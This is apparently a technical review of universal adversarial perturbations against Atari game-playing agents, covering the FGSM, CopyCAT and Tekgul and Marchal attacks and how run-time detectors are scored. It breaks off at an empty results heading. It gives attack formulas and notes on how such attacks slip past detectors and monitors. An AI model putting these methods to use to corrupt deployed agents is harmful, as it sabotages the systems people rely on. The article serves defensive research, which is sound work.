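# Universal adversarial perturbations against game-playing agents, and how to detect them at run time

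## Game-playing agents, universal perturbations and how detectors are scored

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every input of a neural network, changing the network's output for most of those inputs. Researchers first found such patterns for programs that label photographs. The patterns also work against agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game score as the reward. Researchers usually test these attacks on games for the Atari 2600 console. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle against a computer opponent until one side has 21 points, and a well-trained agent wins 21 to 0. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, added a fixed pattern to the images that such an agent receives, changing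 no pixel by more than 1% of the range from black to white. The agent lost 0 to 21 in all ten test games. A player that presses buttons at random does nearly as badly, with an average margin of −20.4 points (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

One defence is a detector, which runs during play and raises an alarm when the input looks tampered with. Some detectors compare frames, some monitor the sequence of actions, and others take measurements inside the network. How well a detector can work depends on what the agent receives and where the attacker interferes.

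### What the agent receives and computes

The Atari emulator produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Each frame the agent receives is called an observation. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to the 84 by 84 pixels that cover the playing area. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so they stacked the last four reduced frames. This stack, called the state, is the network's input and contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this method for the same reason, that a single frame does not show velocity.

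The agent picks an action and holds it for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions a second. (In Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues held actions for three frames, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible in every fourth frame.) The stack contains only the frames at which the agent chooses an action. The oldest image in a state is therefore a fifth of a second older than the newest, and consecutive states share three of their four images, which matters for the attacker.

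The network is small by present standards. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) describes the version that became standard in 2015, which has three convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 512 units and then one output for each action the game allows. The network's activations are the values its units compute for a given state. Training produces the policy, a function from states to actions or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the total score the agent collects in it. In Pong the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

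Three training methods recur in the attack literature. They differ in what the outputs of the network mean.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the value $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

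where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on the future. During play the agent takes the action with the largest value. There is no separate policy network; the policy is simply "take the maximum".

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced its asynchronous form, A3C, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel. In A2C, the copies update together. The network has shared layers followed by two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic gives a single number $V(s)$, the reward expected from this state onwards. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action turned out than the critic's estimate for that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less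 probable.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also has an actor and a critic, and it differs from A2C mainly in how it is trained. Each update uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The clipped objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes any gain from moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so the policy changes in small steps.

All three output a few numbers, one per action, and the agent either picks the action with the largest number or draws one at random, weighted by the numbers. An attacker's perturbation therefore only has to raise one number above another.

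### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the network's output changes. If $x$ is the original input, $f$ the network's decision and $r$ the perturbation, then

$$f(x + r) \neq f(x) \quad \text{with} \quad |r_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is the most by which any single pixel may change. Interpreting it requires knowing the pixel scale. Most work on Atari agents divides the grey levels, which run from 0 to 255, by 255, so that pixels lie between 0 and 1 and one grey level is 0.0039. On that scale, a bound of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels and 0.001 is about a quarter of one. The early image papers used other scales. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a bound of 0.007 against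 the image classifier GoogLeNet, which corresponded to one grey level because GoogLeNet converts its images to a different range.

There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) set side by side in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The attacker can look for the smallest change that alters the output, or can fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and look for the change within it that shifts the output most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes the second route and solves it approximately in one step:

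$$r = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct answer and $J$ is the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. It requires a white-box attacker, who knows the network and its weights.

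Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect a network's output. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. For an Atari state with 28,224 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shift is about 282 times $m$, as much as if 282 pixels had gone from black to white, all in the harmful direction. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all weights have the same size, choosing the signs at random gives a typical shift of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7 times $m$, which is 168 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are close enough to linear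 for the method to succeed often.

### One pattern for all images

FGSM produces a per-state perturbation: a new input needs a new gradient and gives a new pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern could serve for nearly all images. They sought a vector $v$, no larger than a bound $\xi$, such that

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

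where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$ and $1-\delta$ is the share of images the pattern should fool.

Their algorithm starts from $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that carries the perturbed image across the boundary to another label (the first of the two formulations above) and adds that change to $v$. If $v$ then exceeds the bound, the algorithm projects it to the nearest vector within the bound. After each pass over the set, the algorithm computes the fooling rate, which is the fraction of images whose label the pattern changes, and stops once this rate exceeds the target. Later corrections could undo earlier ones, but experiments show that they add up to a useful pattern. The geometry of the classifier's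 decision boundaries explains why.

The test set was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With a bound of 10 grey levels out of 255 (0.039 on the 0-to-1 scale), patterns computed from 10,000 other images had fooling rates ranging from 77.8% on the network VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

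The most informative result from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is their comparison with random noise. For the network CaffeNet, they fixed the length of the perturbation at about 4% of the length of an average image. The universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%. So the networks were fairly tolerant of disturbance in general but very sensitive to a few directions, which were shared across images that looked nothing alike.

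Retraining made the network only slightly less vulnerable to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images containing universal perturbations, then computed a new one against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process did not lower it further. Later robust training methods work better, but a defender who cannot count on removing the weakness has reason to use a detector as well.

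The drop in return is the measure that matters for a game-playing agent, because the fooling rate also counts harmless changes of action. Changing the correct label of a photograph always produces an error, but when an agent's action changes, the ball may be far away, or the new action may do the same thing as the old one. Kos and Song (2017) checked by hand in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down, nothing).

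### The first attacks on Atari agents, 2017

In 2017, two groups independently showed that adversarial examples work against game-playing agents as well as classifiers. Both used a separate perturbation for each state. Their results are now of historical interest and do not describe current agents.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (a forerunner of PPO). FGSM needs a correct answer $y$, and a game doesn't provide one, so they assumed that the trained agent plays well and treated its preferred action as correct. DQN picks the action with the highest value, and this all-or-nothing choice has zero gradient almost everywhere, so they converted the action values into probabilities when computing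 the attack.

In many of the tested combinations of game and method, perturbations bounded by 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale cut the agent's return by half or more. This bound is less than one grey level, so the attacked frame is identical to the clean one when converted back to an ordinary 8-bit image. That makes the result striking but also somewhat artificial, because such an attack can exist only after the frame has been converted to fractional numbers. DQN agents were the most fragile, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed others trained for the same game, though less so when the training method differed, so an attacker without access to an agent's weights can still do harm.

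Kos and Song studied a narrower case, A3C agents playing Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and asked how often an attacker has to act. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect on the agent, while FGSM did serious damage at 0.001. (They give no pixel scale for these bounds, but the size of the numbers suggests 0 to 1.) Perturbing only every tenth frame did not work well, but computing a perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one each time. This points towards a universal perturbation, but ten consecutive frames of Pong look much alike, so the result doesn't show whether one perturbation would work on states from different games.

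They also found that perturbing only the frames for which the agent's own critic predicted a high reward, about 120 in an episode, did far more damage than perturbing 125 frames at regular intervals. An attacker can thus do harm while leaving most of an episode clean, which gives a detector that relies on a steady disturbance less to detect.

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbations of observations among the most extensively studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) applies universal perturbations outside games, to robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations. The results were uneven. For the diffusion policy, a modern type, the success rate on a task named Can fell from 0.99 under random noise to zero under attack, but on an easier task, Lift, it stayed at 0.97.

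### Changing what arrives, or rewriting what is stored

A per-state attack on an Atari agent has a practical flaw because each state is a stack of four frames. FGSM computes its pattern from the complete state, so it can't run until the newest frame arrives, when the other three are already in the agent's memory. The pattern covers all four frames, so to apply it in full, an attacker has to rewrite the three stored ones.

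Tekgul and Marchal consider it too strong to assume that an attacker can write to the agent's memory, since such an attacker could simply replace the contents and would not need faint perturbations. Their attacker can read the network's weights and the agent's memory but cannot change either, and cannot pause the game or return to an earlier state. A universal perturbation fits these limits because the attacker prepares it before the game begins and only has to add it to each incoming frame. The agent itself then stores the altered frame in memory.

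This attacker is weaker than the one in the 2017 papers, but still strong because it knows the weights. In the Atari experiments, Tekgul and Marchal also added the pattern to the preprocessed 84 by 84 grey frames, not to the colour picture on the screen. An attacker who could only alter the screen would need a pattern that still works after the picture is shrunk and converted to grey, which those experiments do not test.

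The distinction also matters for defenders. A detector that compares the newest frame with earlier ones relies on the earlier frames being unperturbed, which they are not if the attacker perturbs every frame from the start of the episode.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors reduce to a number and a threshold. The number measures how unusual the input or the agent's behaviour looks, for instance how far the frame that arrived lies from the frame a model predicted. If it exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 frames, of which an attacker has altered 100, with these invented counts:

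| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked frames | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean frames | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacked frames that raise an alarm (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of clean frames that raise one (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (90 of 135, or 67%).

Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common attacks are. If the attacker alters only 10 of the 1,000 frames, the same detector, with the same 90% and 5% rates, gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so its precision drops to roughly 15%. Precision measured in an experiment where half of the episodes were under attack is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where attacks are rare. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. In the table above, a detector that never raised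 an alarm would be right 90% of the time.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting of the same detector might catch 60 of the attacked frames and flag only 9 of the clean ones, for a true positive rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 1%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector gives a curve that rises steeply near the left edge. The area under the curve summarizes performance in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn attacked frame scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. This number can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it also averages over thresholds that produce too many false alarms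 to be useful.

The unit of counting matters as much as the rates. Some researchers count frames or decision steps and others count whole episodes, and the same rate means very different things in each case. At 15 decisions a second, a false positive rate of 5% per decision step means a false alarm about once a second during clean play.

A true positive rate also depends on the attack used to measure it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and takes it into account, may lower the rate considerably. Tekgul and Marchal point out that this happened to several detectors for image classifiers. A high rate against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

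## One fixed mask per action: the CopyCAT attack

A universal perturbation can ruin an agent's game without letting the attacker choose the agent's actions. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) uses fixed patterns to control those actions. The attacker computes one pattern, called a mask, for each action the game allows, so Pong's six actions would need six masks. At each step of play, a second policy chosen by the attacker, the target policy, observes the game and selects an action. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. If the mask works, the agent takes that action and so follows the target policy.

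The attacker faces the same limits as in Tekgul and Marchal's later work. For each decision, it makes one pass through the target policy and performs one addition, and it computes no gradients during play.

### An earlier constant pattern that only does damage

CopyCAT grew out of a simpler attack. In a workshop paper, *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin looked for one constant pattern that would make an agent play badly. They attacked two kinds of agent on Space Invaders: DQN and Rainbow, a later method that combines several improvements to DQN and usually scores higher. They recorded one clean episode, computed at each step the gradient that would make the agent's own choice less likely, and added these gradients up:

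$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \nabla_{o_i}\, l(\theta, s_i, a_i)\Big).$$

Here $o_i$ is the newest frame in state $s_i$, $a_i$ is the action the agent chose, and $l$ is the loss with $a_i$ as the correct label. This is FGSM with the gradient taken over a whole episode instead of one state.

This form of the pattern changes every pixel by the same amount, and it was ineffective at up to 3 grey levels out of 255. A second form kept the relative sizes of the summed gradients and limited only the pattern's overall length. With a root-mean-square change of 1 grey level per pixel (0.0039 on the 0-to-1 scale), it reduced Rainbow's score to that of random play. For DQN, this took about 2 grey levels. The second form probably works better because it concentrates the change on pixels where the gradient is large and keeps the same direction through the episode, while the first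 changes pixels just as much where the gradients nearly cancel. The small per-pixel limit probably doesn't explain the first form's failure, since Tekgul and Marchal ruined a Pong agent's play with a pattern of at most 2.55 grey levels, which they computed differently.

The constant pattern had to be five to ten times as large as patterns computed afresh for each frame, which reduced both agents to random play at 0.2 grey levels or less. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019), the first version of the CopyCAT paper, reported similar results on Pong, Air Raid and HERO, where a constant pattern of about 1.5 grey levels was generally enough.

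### The objective

For control, the attacker has to raise one particular action above all the others, which is harder than dislodging the agent's favourite. For each action $a$, CopyCAT looks for the mask $\delta_a$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{o_t \in \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \pi\big(a \mid f(o_t + \delta_a,\; o_{1:t-1})\big) - \alpha \lVert \delta_a \rVert_2\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \delta_a \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

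Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of observations recorded while the agent plays undisturbed. The function $f$ builds the state from the newest observation $o_t$ and the earlier ones $o_{1:t-1}$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The mask is universal because the expectation averages over all recorded observations, so it has to work whatever is on the screen.

Because the objective uses the logarithm of the wanted action's probability, raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. The optimisation therefore gives the most weight to states in which the agent strongly prefers another action. For DQN agents, Hussenot and colleagues converted action values into probabilities in the 2019 version, as Huang and colleagues had done, by making the probability of $a$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$ with $T = 0.1$. An action whose value is 0.1 higher than a rival's is then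 2.7 times as likely. This small $T$ keeps the probabilities close to the agent's actual rule of taking the maximum but still leaves a usable gradient.

Besides the usual perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, the objective has a term $\alpha \lVert \delta_a \rVert_2$ that penalizes the mask's overall norm, so pixels that contribute little stay almost unchanged.

The formula in the 2020 paper has a plus sign before this term, which would favour larger masks because the expression is maximised and $\alpha$ is positive. Hussenot and colleagues must have meant a minus sign, as written above. They describe $\alpha$ as a regularisation parameter that gives the attack lower energy for the same $\varepsilon$, and in their experiments the attack succeeded more often as $\alpha$ decreased, as one would expect of a penalty. The 2019 version confirms this. It minimises $-\log \pi(a \mid \cdot)$, a distance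 between the policy and the wanted action, plus $\alpha$ times the squared length of the mask. Rewriting that as a maximisation gives the size term a minus sign. Schott and colleagues leave the size term out when restating the objective in their survey.

When an agent stacks frames, the three older frames in its state already carry masks during an attack, possibly for other actions, and the attacker can't know in advance which ones. In 2019 the researchers prepared for this by adding random noise of up to 50 grey levels to the older frames while computing a mask. The 2020 objective uses clean older frames, yet the resulting masks still worked during play.

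### Testing control by the score

The 2020 experiments attacked trained DQN agents and used a trained Rainbow agent as the target policy. The games were Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, chosen because Rainbow clearly outscores DQN on them. The masks were computed from 10,000 recorded observations, about 11 minutes of play at 15 decisions a second. The games used sticky actions, meaning that the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, so that games play out differently. Each reported point is an average over five separately trained victims, with 80 episodes per victim.

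Using a stronger player as the target makes the score a test of whether the attacker controls the agent. Almost any disturbance lowers an agent's return, so a low return would be weak evidence of control. If DQN under attack scores as highly as Rainbow, the attacker has very probably made it play like Rainbow. Hussenot and colleagues stress that they were not trying to improve DQN.

They also counted how often the agent took the action Rainbow would have taken, but this match rate is misleading on its own. In one setting, 85% of actions matched under the masks, yet the return never reached Rainbow's. (The bound printed for this setting, $\varepsilon = 5$, doesn't fit the others in the paper and is probably a misprint.) At 15 decisions a second, an 85% match rate leaves more than two mismatched actions every second, and one of them may come just as a laser is about to hit. Some actions would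 also have matched without the attack, because the two policies often agree. In the workshop experiments with per-frame patterns, the best returns came only when more than 95% of actions matched.

With $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.04 and a weak size penalty, CopyCAT brought DQN up to Rainbow's return on all three games, and more than 99% of the actions matched, leaving roughly one unwanted action every seven seconds. The paper does not state the pixel scale, but its numbers fit the 0-to-1 scale, on which 0.04 is about 10 grey levels. This is roughly the bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used on photographs and four times the one in Tekgul and Marchal's Pong attack. The 2019 version of the paper allowed much larger changes. Its example mask for Space Invaders changed some pixels by 75 grey levels and was plainly visible, though the paper argued that the mask would not change how a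 human plays.

The baseline was a targeted form of FGSM with the same Rainbow actions as its targets. At every step, it computes a new pattern for the newest frame only.

| Game | FGSM on the newest frame | CopyCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | at most about 75% of actions matched; return below Rainbow's | over 99% matched; return reaches Rainbow's |
| HERO | return below Rainbow's | over 99% matched; return reaches Rainbow's |
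| Air Raid | return below Rainbow's | over 99% matched; return reaches Rainbow's |

The comparison used attacks of equal length ($\ell_2$ norm). When both attacks have the same limit on the change to each pixel, CopyCAT's masks are much shorter, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the mask for the "do nothing" action in Space Invaders had a length of 0.78, compared with 2.52 for FGSM.

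Schott and colleagues judge universal perturbations less effective in general than per-observation ones. CopyCAT's fixed masks still beat FGSM's per-frame patterns because FGSM takes a single gradient step, while CopyCAT optimises each mask at length before the game. When Hussenot and colleagues allowed the per-frame attack several gradient steps in 2019, it brought DQN's return on Space Invaders close to Rainbow's with changes of about 1.5 grey levels. They left multi-step attacks out of the 2020 comparison because computing them at every decision would take too long. CopyCAT therefore beats the per-frame attack that is fast enough for real time, but the experiments don't show that fixed masks are as good as the best per-frame patterns.

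The evidence for full control has a more serious gap. DQN and Rainbow had both learned to score in the same game, so the masks may mostly have corrected an agent already trained towards the same goal. To meet this objection, Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN networks with random weights, which have no skill. CopyCAT made these follow Rainbow too, but FGSM did so at least as well, and the researchers concluded that untrained networks are easier to fool. They did not test a trained victim with a hostile target policy, such as one that loses on purpose, although their introduction gives this as a possible use. With such a policy, the attacker would have to make the trained network take the actions it rates lowest, at the moments when the choice matters most.

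### Attacks without the victim's weights

All the results above assume a white-box attacker. In a preliminary experiment on Air Raid, the attacker had no access to the victim's weights but had four other DQN agents trained for the same game. It computed masks that worked against random mixtures of the four agents' predictions, then queried the victim to pick the best of 100 candidates for each action. These masks still had an effect, but a weaker one than masks computed with the victim's weights. The attacker still knew how the victim was trained and could query it freely, so the experiment tests only a mild limit on the attacker's knowledge. Hussenot and colleagues expect targeted attacks to generally transfer poorly between agents, because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different boundaries between actions.

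They also checked that the method works on images more complex than Atari graphics. A single mask computed from 80 photographs made the image classifier VGG16 label 88% of the test photographs as tiger sharks. They give no pixel bound for this mask, so the 88% can't be compared with the fooling rates for untargeted patterns.

### Targeted patterns since 2020

CopyCAT needs a finished target policy, and for most purposes an attacker would have to build one. *RAT* (2024) criticises this requirement and instead learns the target policy from human preferences while training the attack. *RAT* calls its attack universal because it applies to many tasks, but the attack does not use a fixed pattern.

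Recent work on robots has returned to targeted fixed patterns. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes a fixed visual perturbation computed from the training data and the policy's weights, with one version to disrupt the policy and another to steer it. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked eight world action models, which are robot controllers that predict both the coming video frames and the robot's actions. For each model, they trained one pattern, shared by all cameras and tasks, to push one component of the movement towards its largest value. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels out of 255 (0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale). On the four task suites of the LIBERO benchmark, it cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 94–99% to zero and shifted the movement towards the target by 58–91% of half its range.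 Random noise with the same limit left success rates between 52% and 95% and produced almost no shift in that direction.

These systems are much newer than DQN, and the bound is smaller than CopyCAT's. But the robot attack pushes towards the same value at every step, which is enough to make the task fail. CopyCAT switches between masks as the game requires, so it can make an agent carry out a whole strategy.

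### Alternating masks and detection

Switching also leaves a trace. Suppose a detector subtracts each frame from the next. If the attacker adds the same pattern $v$ to both, the pattern cancels (apart from pixels already at black or white):

$$(o_{t+1} + v) - (o_t + v) = o_{t+1} - o_t.$$

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much perturbations change from frame to frame in attacks on an agent that controls a simulated walker. On its index, a fixed universal pattern scored 0.00 and an attack computed afresh for each frame scored 9.126. With CopyCAT, the difference between consecutive frames contains an extra term $\delta_b - \delta_a$, which is zero when the target policy's action stays the same. When the action changes from $a$ to $b$, this term can change a pixel by up to $2\varepsilon$, about 20 grey levels at the bound of 0.04.

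CopyCAT therefore falls between an attack that uses a single pattern and one that computes a new pattern for every frame. A game with six actions has only 30 possible switches from one mask to another, and each switch adds the same difference between consecutive frames every time it occurs. A detector could in principle distinguish these recurring differences from movement on the screen, even without already knowing the masks. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that the low overall length of their masks makes them harder to detect, but they didn't test a detector. They also point out that detection would not solve the agent's problem, because an agent in the middle of a task may have to keep choosing actions from the same corrupted images.

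CopyCAT is harder to detect from the agent's behaviour than an attack that only degrades its play. An agent under that kind of attack starts to lose and may repeat one action for long stretches. Under CopyCAT it plays like a competent player, and in these experiments its score went up. A monitor that checks for a falling return would not raise an alarm, and one that examines the sequence of actions would have to distinguish one good player's habits from another's.

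## Universal perturbations in real time on Pong, Breakout and Freeway

CopyCAT steers an agent, so it needs one mask per action and a second policy to choose among them. An attacker who only wants the agent to lose doesn't need all of that. Tekgul and Marchal computed fixed patterns to make agents lose and tested them on nine Atari agents. They released the work in 2021 and presented it at the security conference ESORICS in 2022.

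"Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies" proposes three attacks. UAP-S, the state-agnostic version, uses four different patterns, one for each frame in the stack. UAP-O, the observation-agnostic version, puts the same pattern on every frame. OSFW(U) also uses four patterns but calculates them more simply, from the sign of a gradient averaged over recorded states. In all three attacks, the attacker computes the patterns before the game begins.

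### Recording a game and selecting critical states

The attacker watches the agent play one undisturbed episode and saves every state. They also copy the agent's network and do all later computation on the copy. For a DQN agent, the copy gives the action values directly. For A2C and PPO, the attacker copies the critic and is supposed to get action values by evaluating it for each action. But a standard critic takes only the state and returns a single number, so the published formulas leave this step unclear.

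For UAP-S and UAP-O, the attacker then discards the states in which the choice of action hardly matters. A state $s$ counts as critical if

$$\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(Q(s,a))\big] \ge \beta.$$

The softmax turns the action values into positive numbers that add up to 1. Their variance is high when one action stands out, and $\beta$ is the average of this variance over the whole recorded episode. With three actions, softmax outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a variance of 0.21, while 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 have a variance of about 0.00002. When the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent, all the actions have nearly the same value, so the criterion excludes the state. Because $\beta$ is an average for the agent under attack, the criterion adapts to agents whose action values are close together.

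The attacker fits the pattern to selected critical states, but adds it to every frame during play. Kos and Song instead used the agent's critic to decide when to attack.

### DeepFool and the nearest decision boundary

The attacker builds the pattern $r$ with the loop that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for photographs, replacing images with critical states and labels with actions. After each addition to $r$, the attacker clips every entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The loop ends when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the critical states or after a fixed number of passes.

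The formula printed for the clipping step can't be meant literally. It takes the sign of a number that is never negative, so it would set almost every pixel of the pattern to +1, which is the full range from black to white. Tekgul and Marchal must have meant to keep each entry's sign and limit its size to $\varepsilon$.

DeepFool, a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and two co-authors had developed for image classifiers, supplies the smallest extra change that makes the agent switch actions. Suppose that the agent prefers action $m$ and that $l$ is a rival. The two actions have equal values on the boundary between them, so the attacker has to close the gap

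$$g = Q(s,m) - Q(s,l).$$

Let $w = \nabla_s Q(s,l) - \nabla_s Q(s,m)$, which shows how fast each pixel shifts the balance towards the rival. If $Q$ were linear, a change $\Delta r$ would narrow the gap by $w \cdot \Delta r$, and the shortest change that closes it would be

$$\Delta r = \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \text{with length } \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

DeepFool moves the state towards the rival action with the nearest boundary. As an invented example, if the gap $g$ is 0.2 and $w$ has length 4, the step has length 0.05. Spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari state, this step changes each pixel by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of a grey level. A real network isn't linear, so DeepFool recomputes $g$ and $w$ at the new point and repeats the step until the action changes.

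DeepFool, unlike FGSM, changes each pixel in proportion to its influence on the network's output and stops at the decision boundary, so patterns built from its steps leave much of the image almost unchanged. In Tekgul and Marchal's examples, UAP-S and UAP-O are visibly fainter than the other attacks at the same bound on perturbation size.

Pong's duplicate actions should have almost the same value. DeepFool pushes the input across the nearest decision boundary, so it may often just switch the agent from one action to its duplicate. A fooling rate of 95% could therefore include many changes that do not hurt the agent's performance.

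### One pattern per position, or one for every frame

For a stack of four frames, $w$ has four parts, $w_1$ to $w_4$. UAP-S uses them as they are. UAP-O needs the same change on every frame, so it replaces each part with their average:

$$\Delta \tilde r = \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k.$$

The average of the four parts, $\bar w$, is the single pattern $x$ with the smallest summed squared distance to them, $\sum_k \lVert w_k - x \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives $x = \bar w$.

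Averaging makes the step less effective. Under the linear approximation, the averaged step closes only the fraction

$$\frac{4\,\lVert \bar w \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2}$$

of the gap. This fraction is 1 if the four parts are identical, one quarter if they are equally long and at right angles to each other, and zero if they cancel out. Some cancelling is likely in a game such as Pong. The network has to infer the ball's direction from differences between frames, so a bright pixel may favour an action in the newest frame and count against it in an older one. This probably helps to explain why UAP-O took almost four times as long to compute as UAP-S for the DQN agent on Pong and was somewhat weaker at the same bound.

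UAP-O is easier to apply, however, because it uses the same pattern for every position in the state. Tekgul and Marchal describe an agent that builds a state at every fourth observation and an attacker who adds the matching pattern to each frame as it arrives. With UAP-S, which uses a different pattern for each position, this works properly only if every state consists of four new frames. In the usual Atari set-up, three frames carry over to the next state, and each moves back one position but keeps the pattern for its old one. The attacker would have to rewrite stored frames, which the threat model rules out, or accept patterns in the wrong positions. OSFW(U) has the same problem. UAP-O avoids it, so its results are the most reliable evidence that an attacker can succeed without access to the agent's memory.

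### OSFW and OSFW(U)

Xiao and colleagues published an earlier attack, OSFW, in 2019. The attacker averages the gradient of the loss over the first $k$ states of an episode and adds the sign of the result to all remaining states. This perturbation is universal only within that episode and depends on its first $k$ states. Computing it takes several seconds while the game is running.

Tekgul and Marchal turned this into OSFW(U) by taking the $k$ states from the recorded episode:

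$$r = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \nabla_{s_i}\big(-\log Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the action the agent chose in state $s_i$. (An action value can be negative and then has no logarithm, so $Q$ here presumably stands for the values after a softmax.) This version uses neither DeepFool nor the selection of critical states.

The recipe for OSFW(U) closely resembles that of the first constant pattern of Hussenot and colleagues. That pattern had no effect on Space Invaders at up to 3 grey levels, but OSFW(U) ruined a DQN agent's play on Pong at 2.55. The experiments used different games, and OSFW(U) has a separate pattern for each position in the stack instead of a single one. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

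Tekgul and Marchal suspected that OSFW and OSFW(U) depend on the close resemblance between states in an Atari game. They tested this by applying OSFW(U) to VGG-16, which classifies photographs, with a bound of 10 grey levels out of 255. It changed at most 30% of the labels, compared with 78% for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on which UAP-S is based. The simple average is therefore good enough for games in which successive states look alike, but it would probably be much less effective in more varied environments.

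### Results on nine agents

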